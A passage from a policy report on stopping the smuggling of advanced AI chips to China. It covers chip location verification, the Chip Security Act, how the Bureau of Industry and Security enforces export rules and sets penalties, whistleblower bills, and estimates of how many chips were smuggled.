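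Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use a private fibre line to make a chip seem closer to a server than it is. A direct line is faster than normal internet routes, so this would work if the distance calculation allows for the usual detours, but not if it assumes signals travel at 200 km per millisecond, the maximum speed in ordinary fibre. Radio signals are faster, at almost 300 km per millisecond. To exclude Hainan even if a smuggler used radio, the server in Singapore would have to require a reply within about 13 milliseconds, which should still be easy for a chip in Johor.

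A hacked landmark server is a more serious problem, since whoever controls it can report any reply time. Requiring consistent results from several servers run by different organisations would help.

The method also has two limits that do not involve cheating. A chip in a crate cannot reply, so the method misses a diversion between the factory and the data centre until the chip fails to appear. A chip's location also does not show who is using it. If a Malaysian company lets a Chinese developer use 1,000 H200s in Johor over the internet, every chip will still pass the location check.

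### Nvidia's software

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers can use it to monitor their chips across several data centres, and it could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia has also confirmed that it is developing software to locate chips from the delay in messages to its servers, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips.

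The fleet software is voluntary, so a smuggler can choose not to install it, but it makes the industry's technical objection harder to sustain. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking that Congress was considering "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, says Nvidia's staff told him in private that they could do it. "They never put anything in writing," he said, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, so the claim rests on the account of Foster, who is a sponsor of the bill.

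### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Foster as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version (FDD Action, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-July, it was one of three chip bills set to go into the Senate's version, according to *Tech* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Banks. The other two were the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs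 the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House could vote on the bill that week, but the tracking requirements were not law as of 8 December. In May, the Senate had passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, to reward whistleblowers who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

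The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House in June shows how the requirement would work, though negotiators may have changed details since. The Commerce Department would require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI data-centre chips and the computers that contain them. The mechanism could be any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
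- periodic statements by a US company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- timed replies to a landmark server
- another method that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

So the bill does not make location verification compulsory. Commerce could satisfy it with audits alone, or set different requirements for different countries and companies. If the president signed the June version at the end of December 2026, the main deadlines would be:

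| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule and basic requirement | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the study | December 2030 |

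Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complains that these deadlines are too long, since the original bill allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which would let a dishonest buyer prepare. The second objection is more important, and Commerce could fix the problem in its regulations.

The bill also became weaker between March and June. Under the March text, the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. Under the June text, it "may include" one. Without that duty, a company could learn that 400 chips had stopped replying and not tell BIS. The bill also allows Commerce to keep a register of each chip's location and user, but doesn't require it. Commerce can waive the requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness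 and it meets certain other conditions.

Another gap is that the June text does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips sold in the United States while they remain there, so a processor that Hao Global bought in Houston might still have left the country without a mechanism. Nvidia could close much of this gap by putting the same firmware on every chip, but someone would also have to check the chips sold domestically.

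### The dispute over back doors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, meaning hidden ways to reach or control the chip from outside. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Days later its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and that adding such features would help hackers. He cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which a researcher found a serious flaw.

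That argument is strong against kill switches, because a hacker who found the switch could shut down thousands of data centres. It is weaker against location verification, because a chip that signs a random number does not let anyone read its data or turn it off. Still, new firmware can contain mistakes, and a customer cannot easily tell what closed software does.

The June text says that nothing in it should be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, a "geofence" that stops a chip from working in certain places, or physical changes to the hardware. This is meant to reassure customers, but it is not quite a ban, since Commerce might still require such a feature under its other powers. A clear prohibition would help Nvidia reassure a worried buyer in Malaysia or Brazil.

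Technical measures could also build trust. Nvidia could publish the code that handles the requests and let outside laboratories test it. A data centre could set its firewall to let the software send only the short messages that the check needs.

Industry groups fear that foreign customers will prefer chips without tracking. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that location checks protect privacy and would let BIS approve more exports, because it would no longer have to choose between broad bans and large-scale smuggling. In June 2026 a group of companies also backed the bill, in a letter that rejected the warnings about lost sales, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. An increase in exports is plausible but uncertain, because the June text asks Commerce only to recommend any looser rules for chips with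 a mechanism, not to adopt them.

These reassurances may not satisfy Beijing, which denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains when they moved towards the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its regulators have a reason to keep doubting Nvidia whatever the code shows. But the checks are mainly meant to find chips sold elsewhere, so losing some sales in China would not defeat their purpose. Signed replies would also be useful for the H200s that went to China legally, because BIS could match each chip to its licence and tell it apart from a smuggled one.

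Chips already sold are a harder problem. An honest owner can install new firmware on an H100, but a smuggler will keep the old version. The A100, which the Florida defendants allegedly exported, predates the signing features that Nvidia introduced with the H100. BIS would therefore get no reply from many smuggled chips, or from chips that honest owners had not updated. The method would become more useful as newer chips replaced the old ones. Nvidia could speed this up by providing repairs and software updates only for chips that pass the check.

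### Random visits or regular signals

Random sampling can reveal a lot from a few chips. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and an inspector picks *n* at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is approximately:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share missing | 10 chips checked | 50 chips checked | 300 chips checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | More than 99% | More than 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | More than 99% |
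| 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |

In a large data centre, 50 signed replies would probably reveal that the owner had sold one chip in twenty. A sample of 300 from all exported chips would show whether about 1% had gone missing, however many had been exported.

The same sample would probably miss a small smuggling ring. Suppose there are a million controlled chips abroad and one ring has diverted 400 of them, the number the Florida group allegedly exported. Only 0.04% of the chips would be missing, so a check of 300 would have an 11% chance of including at least one of them. BIS would have to check about 7,500 chips to raise that chance to 95%.

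Cost makes that difficult. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the average pay and benefits of the BIS employees who would administer the bill at $240,000 a year. If an inspector made 40 visits a year, with $4,000 of travel for each, a visit would cost about $10,000. If the 300 sampled chips were spread over 200 sites, inspecting them all once would cost about $2 million.

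Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware for location verification would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. For a million chips, even the highest figure works out to $12.50 per chip a year, compared with a price of perhaps $30,000 per chip. Running the servers for a year would cost about as much as one to six rounds of visits, but the servers could check every participating chip every day.

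They would produce a list of chips that didn't reply, most of them for innocent reasons. If owners replace 0.45% of their processors a year, 4,500 of the million would stop replying for that reason alone, more than ten times as many as the ring took. But broken chips should be scattered across many owners, while the ring's 400 would probably trace back to one or two buyers. BIS could ask those buyers for a video tour the same day and send inspectors if the answers were poor. This would direct visits to where they are most useful, but it depends on a register of who bought which chip and on companies reporting chips that stop replying. The June text left both optional.

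## Investigating and punishing violations

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns that controlled chips have been diverted, it can respond with anything from a warning letter to a referral for prosecution. It can take the quick measures with little proof, and these mostly stop future shipments. Severe measures require more evidence and often come years after the chips have shipped.

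| Tool | Who decides | What they must show | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter imposing a licence requirement | BIS | A risk of diversion or forbidden use | Takes effect on receipt |
| Seizure | Customs officers or federal agents, then a court | Probable cause to seize, and more to keep the goods | Hours or days |
| Temporary denial order | BIS's assistant secretary for export enforcement | An imminent or ongoing violation | Takes effect at once |
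| Entity Listing | The End-User Review Committee | Reasonable cause to believe that a party acts against US security or foreign policy | Usually months |
| Civil penalty | BIS, after a hearing if the company contests the charges | A violation, but not intent | Often years |
| Criminal penalty | Prosecutors and a grand jury bring charges, and a trial jury decides guilt | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | Often years |

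### How a case begins

Many investigations start with a tip from an employee or competitor, or with a voluntary disclosure, in which a company reports its own suspected violation. No proof is required at this stage. Under a 2022 policy described by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS assigns an agent and a Commerce Department lawyer to disclosures that suggest a serious violation, and a Justice Department lawyer joins them in the most serious cases.

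Disclosing a violation halves the starting point for a civil penalty. BIS also counts it against a company if the company finds a significant violation and deliberately doesn't disclose it.

A company that fears criminal charges has to approach the Justice Department as well. Under a March 2026 policy, the department will decline to prosecute a company that discloses voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, if there are no aggravating circumstances. Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues warn in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) that a company that tells only BIS generally gets no credit from prosecutors, though prosecutors can make an exception for a good-faith disclosure.

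### Stopping the next shipment

BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular product now needs a licence for a particular customer or country. BIS can do this without publishing a new rule first, even if the company has done nothing wrong. The November 2024 order that stopped TSMC from sending advanced AI chips to China came within weeks of the teardown of Huawei's card.

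BIS used the same method against SMIC. According to Kharon, it first told suppliers that they needed a licence to send SMIC certain equipment. In December 2020 it put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the requirement to everything subject to US export rules. A letter binds only the companies that receive it, so a competitor may keep selling without knowing about it. But a recipient can hardly plead ignorance, as the American equipment maker Applied Materials later found.

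Seizure is the only one of these tools that takes the chips away. In the Florida case, the government is seeking to keep the 50 H200s that agents intercepted. But American agents can generally seize only chips that are still in the United States.

A temporary denial order bars a company or person from some or, typically, all transactions under the US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these orders for up to 180 days without first hearing the other side, according to its *Penalties*. It can renew an order for another 180 days, or for up to a year if there is a pattern of violations. Other companies may not take part in an export transaction with the denied party, so its shippers and suppliers have to stop dealing with it. This could close a small reseller within days, although the owner may start another company.

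An Entity Listing has no fixed end date, but it takes longer to impose. BIS listed Sophgo about three months after the teardown. It listed Megaspeed in November 2026, about 17 months after BIS agents visited the company in Singapore. The delay may have been partly deliberate, because a public listing warns suspects that investigators are interested in them.

### The limits on fines and prison terms

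For each violation, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Twice the value is the greater amount for any sale above about $187,000, which is less than the price of one H200 server, so the value of the sale nearly always sets the limit in AI chip cases.

BIS usually opens with a proposed charging letter and tries to settle. If the talks fail, it can bring the case before an administrative law judge, add charges and seek a larger sum. Under a general federal time limit, BIS has five years from each violation to bring a case. For Sophgo's first orders in 2023, that period ends in 2028 unless TSMC agrees to extend it. BIS treats such an agreement as cooperation.

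Each wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The financial penalty can be much larger, because general federal law also allows a court to impose a fine of up to twice the gain from a crime and to order forfeiture of the proceeds. After a conviction, the Commerce Department can deny export privileges for up to ten years.

Wilfulness means the person knew the conduct was unlawful, which is hard to prove without private messages or a cooperating witness. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes the kind of message prosecutors hope to find. After Matthew Kelly allegedly drafted a pitch to potential partners in the Thailand scheme, Stanley Yi Zheng allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA," and added that mentioning it would draw the US government's attention. The exchange took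 place in March 2024, and agents arrested Zheng two years later.

### What TSMC could owe

BIS calculates a civil settlement in two steps. It first sets a base amount, which depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious. It then adjusts that amount for other circumstances. The limits come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*. For wafers worth $500 million, as SemiAnalysis estimated, they are:

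| | TSMC disclosed voluntarily | TSMC did not |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the value: $250 million | Up to the full value: $500 million |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum: $500 million | Up to the legal maximum: $1 billion |

The $1 billion that Reuters reported is therefore the legal maximum for an order of this size:

2 × $500 million = $1 billion

The "or more" could mean that the orders were worth more than $500 million or that BIS was looking at other sales too. BIS can also bring several charges over one shipment, for example if the paperwork was false, and each charge has its own maximum penalty, but in settlements it generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction.

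Whether TSMC qualifies for the voluntary disclosure discount in the left-hand column depends on dates that are not public. TSMC reportedly told the US government about the match after TechInsights found it. Under the export rules, a disclosure counts as voluntary only if it arrives before a US agency has learned substantially the same information from another source and begun an inquiry. If Commerce had already begun an inquiry into the teardown findings, TSMC would lose the discount, though it could still get credit for cooperating.

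BIS decides whether a case is egregious mainly by considering wilfulness or recklessness, what managers knew, and the harm to the purpose of the controls. The harm was severe, since the dies went into most of Huawei's AI processors for two years. The other two factors depend on whether TSMC should have recognised that Sophgo's order was for Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* concludes that the order should probably have raised alarms, and BIS's 2022 advice to foundries makes TSMC's position harder to defend.

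TSMC later cut off Sophgo, and in early 2025 it ended its relationship with PowerAIR, a Singapore company, after an internal investigation raised concerns about possible export violations. These actions should help TSMC, because BIS counts such steps as mitigation.

Based on the public evidence, a penalty of up to $500 million would be easier to defend than the maximum. That would change if investigators found that an engineer had recognised the Ascend design and a manager had let the order proceed.

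### Why settlements differ so much

| Company | Year | Value of the sales | BIS penalty | Penalty as share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 2023 | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| GlobalFoundries | 2024 | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% |
| Cadence | 2025 | Not comparable | $95 million | Not comparable |
| Applied Materials | 2026 | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
| Bosch | 2026 | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |

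GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, is the closest precedent by type of business. It sent 74 shipments of wafers to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packaging company on the Entity List. GlobalFoundries blamed a data-entry error, reported the shipments itself and cooperated. At the rate GlobalFoundries was fined, TSMC would pay only about $15 million. BIS would have trouble justifying the same leniency, because GlobalFoundries shipped a small quantity by mistake, while TSMC spent well over a year filling orders for a chip that needed a licence for any Chinese buyer.

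Bosch, the German engineering group, sold motion and other small sensors to Huawei through two subsidiaries from September 2020 to September 2024. Bosch made the sensors outside the United States, but the equipment it used brought them under the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) gives the penalty as $36,184,680, almost exactly half the value of the sales. Half is normally the highest starting point BIS uses to set a penalty in a disclosed case that is not egregious.

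The Justice Department's National Security Division declined to prosecute Bosch, its first such decision under the March policy. In its letter to Bosch's lawyers, the Department of Justice (2026) cited the disclosure, the company's cooperation and the 66 people it had added to its trade compliance staff. The department noted Bosch's position that the mistakes were not wilful, and chose not to investigate further. The letter does not protect individual employees.

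Applied Materials began building ion implanters, machines used in making chips, in the United States and sent them to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and testing. From there they went to SMIC without a licence. The company reasoned that the Korean work changed the machines so much that they became foreign-made. BIS rejected this and, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), cited evidence that the company had actively evaded the controls after receiving an "is informed" letter in 2020.

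So BIS treated Bosch as a company that had misunderstood the rule, and Applied Materials as one that understood it and looked for a way around it. This is largely why Applied Materials paid four times as much as Bosch for each dollar of sales. Most companies settle for less than the maximum, often much less, according to an enforcement update on Mondaq. The Justice Department closed its investigation of Applied Materials without charges, but BIS can take a harsh view of a company's motives in a civil settlement without having to convince a jury.

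The settlement also required two internal audits and included a three-year export ban, suspended as long as the company complies. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds in *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible have left the company.

Cadence, which makes chip-design software, admitted that employees had transferred its technology to a Chinese university that the US government links to nuclear-weapons simulation. These employees knew the customer named on the orders was an alias for the university. Cadence pleaded guilty and also paid criminal fines and forfeitures. BIS warns in its guidelines that such combined settlements may have limited use as precedents.

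The largest standalone BIS penalty is still the one against Seagate, which sold hard drives to Huawei after other suppliers had stopped. The penalty was 27% of the value of the sales, which looks lenient beside Bosch's 50%, particularly as Seagate had not disclosed the sales. But in September 2024 BIS changed its guidelines to tie penalties directly to the value of the transaction, so Seagate would probably face a larger penalty today.

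In November 2026 the US Departments of Commerce and Justice said that penalties had reached new highs, "an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration". They did not explain the figure, which cannot be the increase in total penalties. Seagate alone paid $300 million under President Biden, and eighteen times that would be $5.4 billion, but the three settlements since 2025 in the table total about $384 million. The departments may have compared typical penalties or particular periods.

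### Whether the penalties deter

A company that thinks only about money will break the rules if the profit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The chance at which the two are equal is:

break-even chance = profit ÷ penalty

Bosch is a good test because its profit is public. Bosch and the government agreed that the company made $11.43 million before tax on the sales. Bosch also agreed to give up that profit, but each of the two agencies credited what it paid the other, so its total cost was about $36.2 million. With a penalty of that size, a violator would break even on average if the chance of being penalized were 11.43 ÷ 36.18, or 32%.

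| Penalty on Bosch's sales | Amount | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| As paid, after disclosure | $36.2 million | 32% |
| Undisclosed, not egregious, at the limit | $72.4 million | 16% |
| Undisclosed and egregious, at the limit | $144.7 million | 8% |

A company expecting the maximum penalty would therefore lose money on average if investigators caught more than one violation in twelve. In theory, that is a fairly strong deterrent, but it weakens if the company expects to settle for less or if the penalty comes years after the profit, as it did for Bosch. Deterring sales of more profitable goods also requires a higher chance of detection. TSMC's operating margin in 2023 and 2024 was around 44%, which suggests a profit of about $220 million on $500 million of wafers. Even with the maximum penalty of $1 billion, the chance of detection would have to exceed 22% for such a sale to lose money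 on average.

By the same calculation, the penalty discount may not be enough to persuade a company to disclose a violation. If a company in Bosch's position discovers a violation that nobody else knows about, reporting it costs $36.2 million for certain, while staying silent risks $72.4 million. Silence is therefore cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 50%, or above 25% if the silence itself makes the case egregious. A company with a well-hidden violation may still think its chance of being caught is lower than that. Fear of prosecution, or of an employee reporting the violation first, probably encourages disclosure more than the discount does.

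David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee that present fines were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). He compared the fixed limit of about $374,000 with one of roughly $1.2 million for illegal arms exports. The difference matters only for small sales, because fines can already reach twice the value of the sale, which is more than $1.2 million for any sale above $600,000. For large chip orders, the multiplier and the chance of detection matter much more.

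The Bosch case also shows that fines do not deter companies that misunderstand the rules. Bosch's US export-control team had only two employees, and the company misread the foreign direct product rule. Several suppliers raised the problem, and one mentioned the $300 million that Seagate had paid, according to Rosenbaum and colleagues, but Bosch carried on. The Seagate fine had evidently frightened the supplier, but people at Bosch did not realise that they were breaking the same rule. Training would have helped more, yet CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from September 2026, finds that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen.

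Fines work less well against smugglers, because a front company with an empty bank account cannot pay twice the value of its shipments and a fugitive in China does not have to. The main threats are prison and losing the goods. Prison deters a reseller living in Texas far more than a financier who never enters the United States. If a smuggler buys a server for $300,000 and can resell it in China for $450,000, seizures alone make the trade unprofitable only when agents take more than one server in three. These prices are assumptions, but they suggest why an industry investigator quoted by Gerut thought the money was "just too good".

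### Paying informants and raising the limits

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would raise the chance of detection by paying people who report violations. An informant whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the amount the government collects. If a tip had led the government to collect a $500 million penalty over the Sophgo orders, the award would have been $50 million to $150 million.

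Informants don't have to be US citizens, and they can report anonymously at first. The bill excludes individuals on the Entity List, but not other employees of listed companies, so an engineer at Sophgo, TSMC or even Huawei could have qualified. This is the bill's greatest strength, because most people who know what a front company is doing are its own staff and suppliers.

The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. An employer that punished an informant might have to reinstate the person and pay double the lost wages. This protection would help a worker in California more than one in Shenzhen, who might face arrest for talking to a foreign government.

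Compliance staff and internal auditors generally could not claim an award for what they learned in those jobs, since their employers pay them to find problems. They could claim one if they reasonably believed the company was obstructing an investigation, or if they had reported the matter internally at least 120 days earlier. The second exception would give a company about four months to disclose a violation before its compliance officer could seek an award for reporting it.

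The programme is meant to reward tips that lead to fines or forfeited property, but the bill calculates the award only from the fine. Under a literal reading, a warehouse worker whose call led agents to seize 50 smuggled processors from a bankrupt front company might receive nothing. Adding a share of the forfeited goods' value to the award would fix this.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously, according to the Office of Senator Warner. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* dates the vote to 20 May 2026. A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, and in June Congress Docket listed it as still awaiting a vote by the full House. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

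A second proposal, the ECRA Penalty Increase Act, would raise the maximum civil penalty from twice to four times the value of a transaction, and the alternative fixed statutory sum from $300,000 to $1.2 million (Office of Rep. Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025). For Bosch's sales, the maximum would be about $289 million and the break-even chance would be 4%. The bill was still in committee in February 2026 (LegisTrack, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*). It would apply only to violations committed after it became law, so it could not raise TSMC's penalty for Sophgo's orders.

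The whistleblower bill looks like the more useful of the two. Higher penalty limits do little about a scheme that nobody discovers, and BIS already settles most cases well below the current ones.

### Fining a foundry that the United States needs

A heavy fine on TSMC would arguably hurt the United States, because TSMC makes the processors of Nvidia and nearly every other American designer of advanced chips. TSMC could pass the cost on to its American customers, who have few alternative suppliers, or spend less on its US factories. When Reuters reported the possible penalty in April 2025, TSMC had just promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States, and the US and Taiwanese governments were renegotiating their trade relationship.

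The financial part of this argument is weak. TSMC earned about $36 billion in 2024, so $1 billion is roughly ten days' profit and 1% of the promised investment. TSMC would probably not abandon factories built for Nvidia and Apple over a sum of that size.

The argument against cutting TSMC off is much stronger. A denial order would stop it from buying American equipment and parts, which would soon interrupt the supply of the chips that the controls are meant to keep in American hands. TSMC's managers know this, so BIS cannot credibly threaten them with a suspended export ban like the one it imposed on Applied Materials. A fine is one of the few punishments BIS could carry out, which is a reason not to waive it.

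If TSMC did report the match promptly and still paid the maximum fine, other foundries might conclude that disclosure is not worth it. BIS could reduce that risk by stating how much it took off the fine because of the disclosure.

BIS can also suspend part of a penalty during a probation period. It could fine TSMC a large sum and collect the suspended part only if the company failed to compare new layouts with those of barred customers, or to account for large dies after packaging. TSMC would then have a financial reason to make the checks that might have caught Sophgo.

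## How many chips get through, and what the agencies have to work with

Whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs larger fines or more inspectors depends partly on how many chips get past it, and nobody has a direct count. Researchers estimate the number from customs statistics, indictments, resellers' advertisements and the purchasing notices of Chinese institutions, and their estimates have very wide ranges.

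### Customs figures that disagree

The newest evidence is a gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion difference. Importers have little reason to hide servers from Chinese customs because reselling controlled chips is legal in China, but exporters have good reason to declare the servers as something else when they leave Malaysia.

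The gap also has innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. A server built in Malaysia and sent through Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Many servers also contain no AI chips. But the comparison leaves out every route that avoids Malaysia, so it is better evidence that smuggling was substantial than of how much there was.

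Purchasing notices also offer clues, because public institutions often have to name the model they want in a tender. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, partly through university purchases. But a tender shows demand rather than delivery, and the chip may have entered China before the controls. Private companies, which are probably the largest buyers, don't usually publish tenders.

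### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the total number of chips smuggled into China. Its median is 660,000 "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. A newer B200 counts as more than two, and an older A100 as about a third.

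Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways and blended the results. It first listed 12 alleged cases of diversion, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, then scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

total smuggled = known diversion ÷ share of smuggling detected

The median for this method is 530,000. At Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25%, that implies roughly 132,000 H100-equivalents of known diversion after the discounts. Holding that figure fixed shows how much depends on the detection rate:

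| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 165,000 |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 10% | 1.3 million |

Nobody has measured how often chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its guess partly on studies of other crimes, in which about 25% of tax evasion cases and 33% of corporate fraud cases come to light.

Two cases also make up 89% of the listed computing power: the servers that Super Micro employees allegedly diverted, and the chips apparently missing from Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure comes from a Bloomberg investigation. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. The other 50,000 could be in China, or some could have been in a warehouse or on a ship when Nvidia counted. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

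For the second method, Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 vendors were active in China in 2024, and that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added a share for buyers who bypass these vendors, and got a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents. The vendor numbers come largely from newspaper reporters who contacted sellers in 2024. Advertisements are weak evidence, because a broker can offer chips it doesn't have, and two brokers can offer the same chips.

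Other estimates look similar. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI sets the three side by side:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
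| Chips, 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

This agreement would be stronger evidence if the estimates were independent, but ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about vendors. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are off in the same direction. Epoch AI's range is probably also too narrow, because it averaged random draws from its two methods. Averaging cancels out errors only if the methods make different ones, and these two rely on some of the same cases.

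### Comparing the leaks

Smuggling is only one of the ways China has obtained computing power. The table compares the main ones by theoretical speed, using the earlier estimate of how many Huawei processors the Sophgo dies could supply.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | To the end of 2025 |
| TSMC dies from Sophgo's orders | 590,000–860,000 | Ordered in 2023 and 2024 |
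| Nvidia H20s sold lawfully | 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 |
| Hopper chips sold under licence | About 80,000 | Nvidia's third quarter of 2026 |
| Huawei's total output | 880,000 | 2026 |

The fourth row is based on an assumed price of $30,000 a chip. The last row overlaps with the second, because Huawei was still using up foreign dies in 2026.

On these figures, the Sophgo orders were about as large as all smuggling through 2025, detected or not, and the estimates are too uncertain to show which was larger by volume. The smuggled chips were probably more useful. DeepSeek reportedly measured Huawei's processors at 60% of an H100's performance, which would make them equivalent to only about 450,000 to 650,000 H100s.

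The Sophgo leak was the worse failure of enforcement, though, because it was easier to stop. It went through one customer at one foundry, whereas smuggling involves dozens of sellers and several countries. Comparing the design with Huawei's old one might have stopped the leak before production. The value of the orders gave little warning. Sophgo's wafers cost an estimated $500 million, while the smuggled chips would have cost about $12 billion at the prices in the Super Micro case. Huawei also had to pay for memory and packaging, but bare dies are still a cheap way to buy controlled computing power.

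Renting chips abroad may have mattered as much as either leak. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). Most of that comes from domestic companies and from chips that Chinese customers use over the internet. Epoch AI says smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power, excluding rented chips. The same 660,000 would be about a quarter of ChinaTalk's total.

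### Why arrests cannot show the trend

By Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from smugglers switching to more powerful models. These estimates cannot show whether smuggling has fallen since the prosecutions of 2026.

Counting prosecutions or seizures doesn't help much in estimating how many chips are smuggled, because both counts depend on the investigators as well as the smugglers. Suppose smuggling falls from 300,000 chips a year to 200,000, while extra agents raise the share detected from 10% to 20%. The number of chips in known cases would rise from 30,000 to 40,000, even though smuggling had dropped by a third.

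Cases also become public late, and a single one can greatly change the known total. The alleged Super Micro scheme began in about 2024 and became public in March 2026, in an indictment that roughly doubled the computing power in Epoch AI's list. A chart of smuggling by date of indictment would show a large jump that month, although the defendants had probably stopped smuggling by then.

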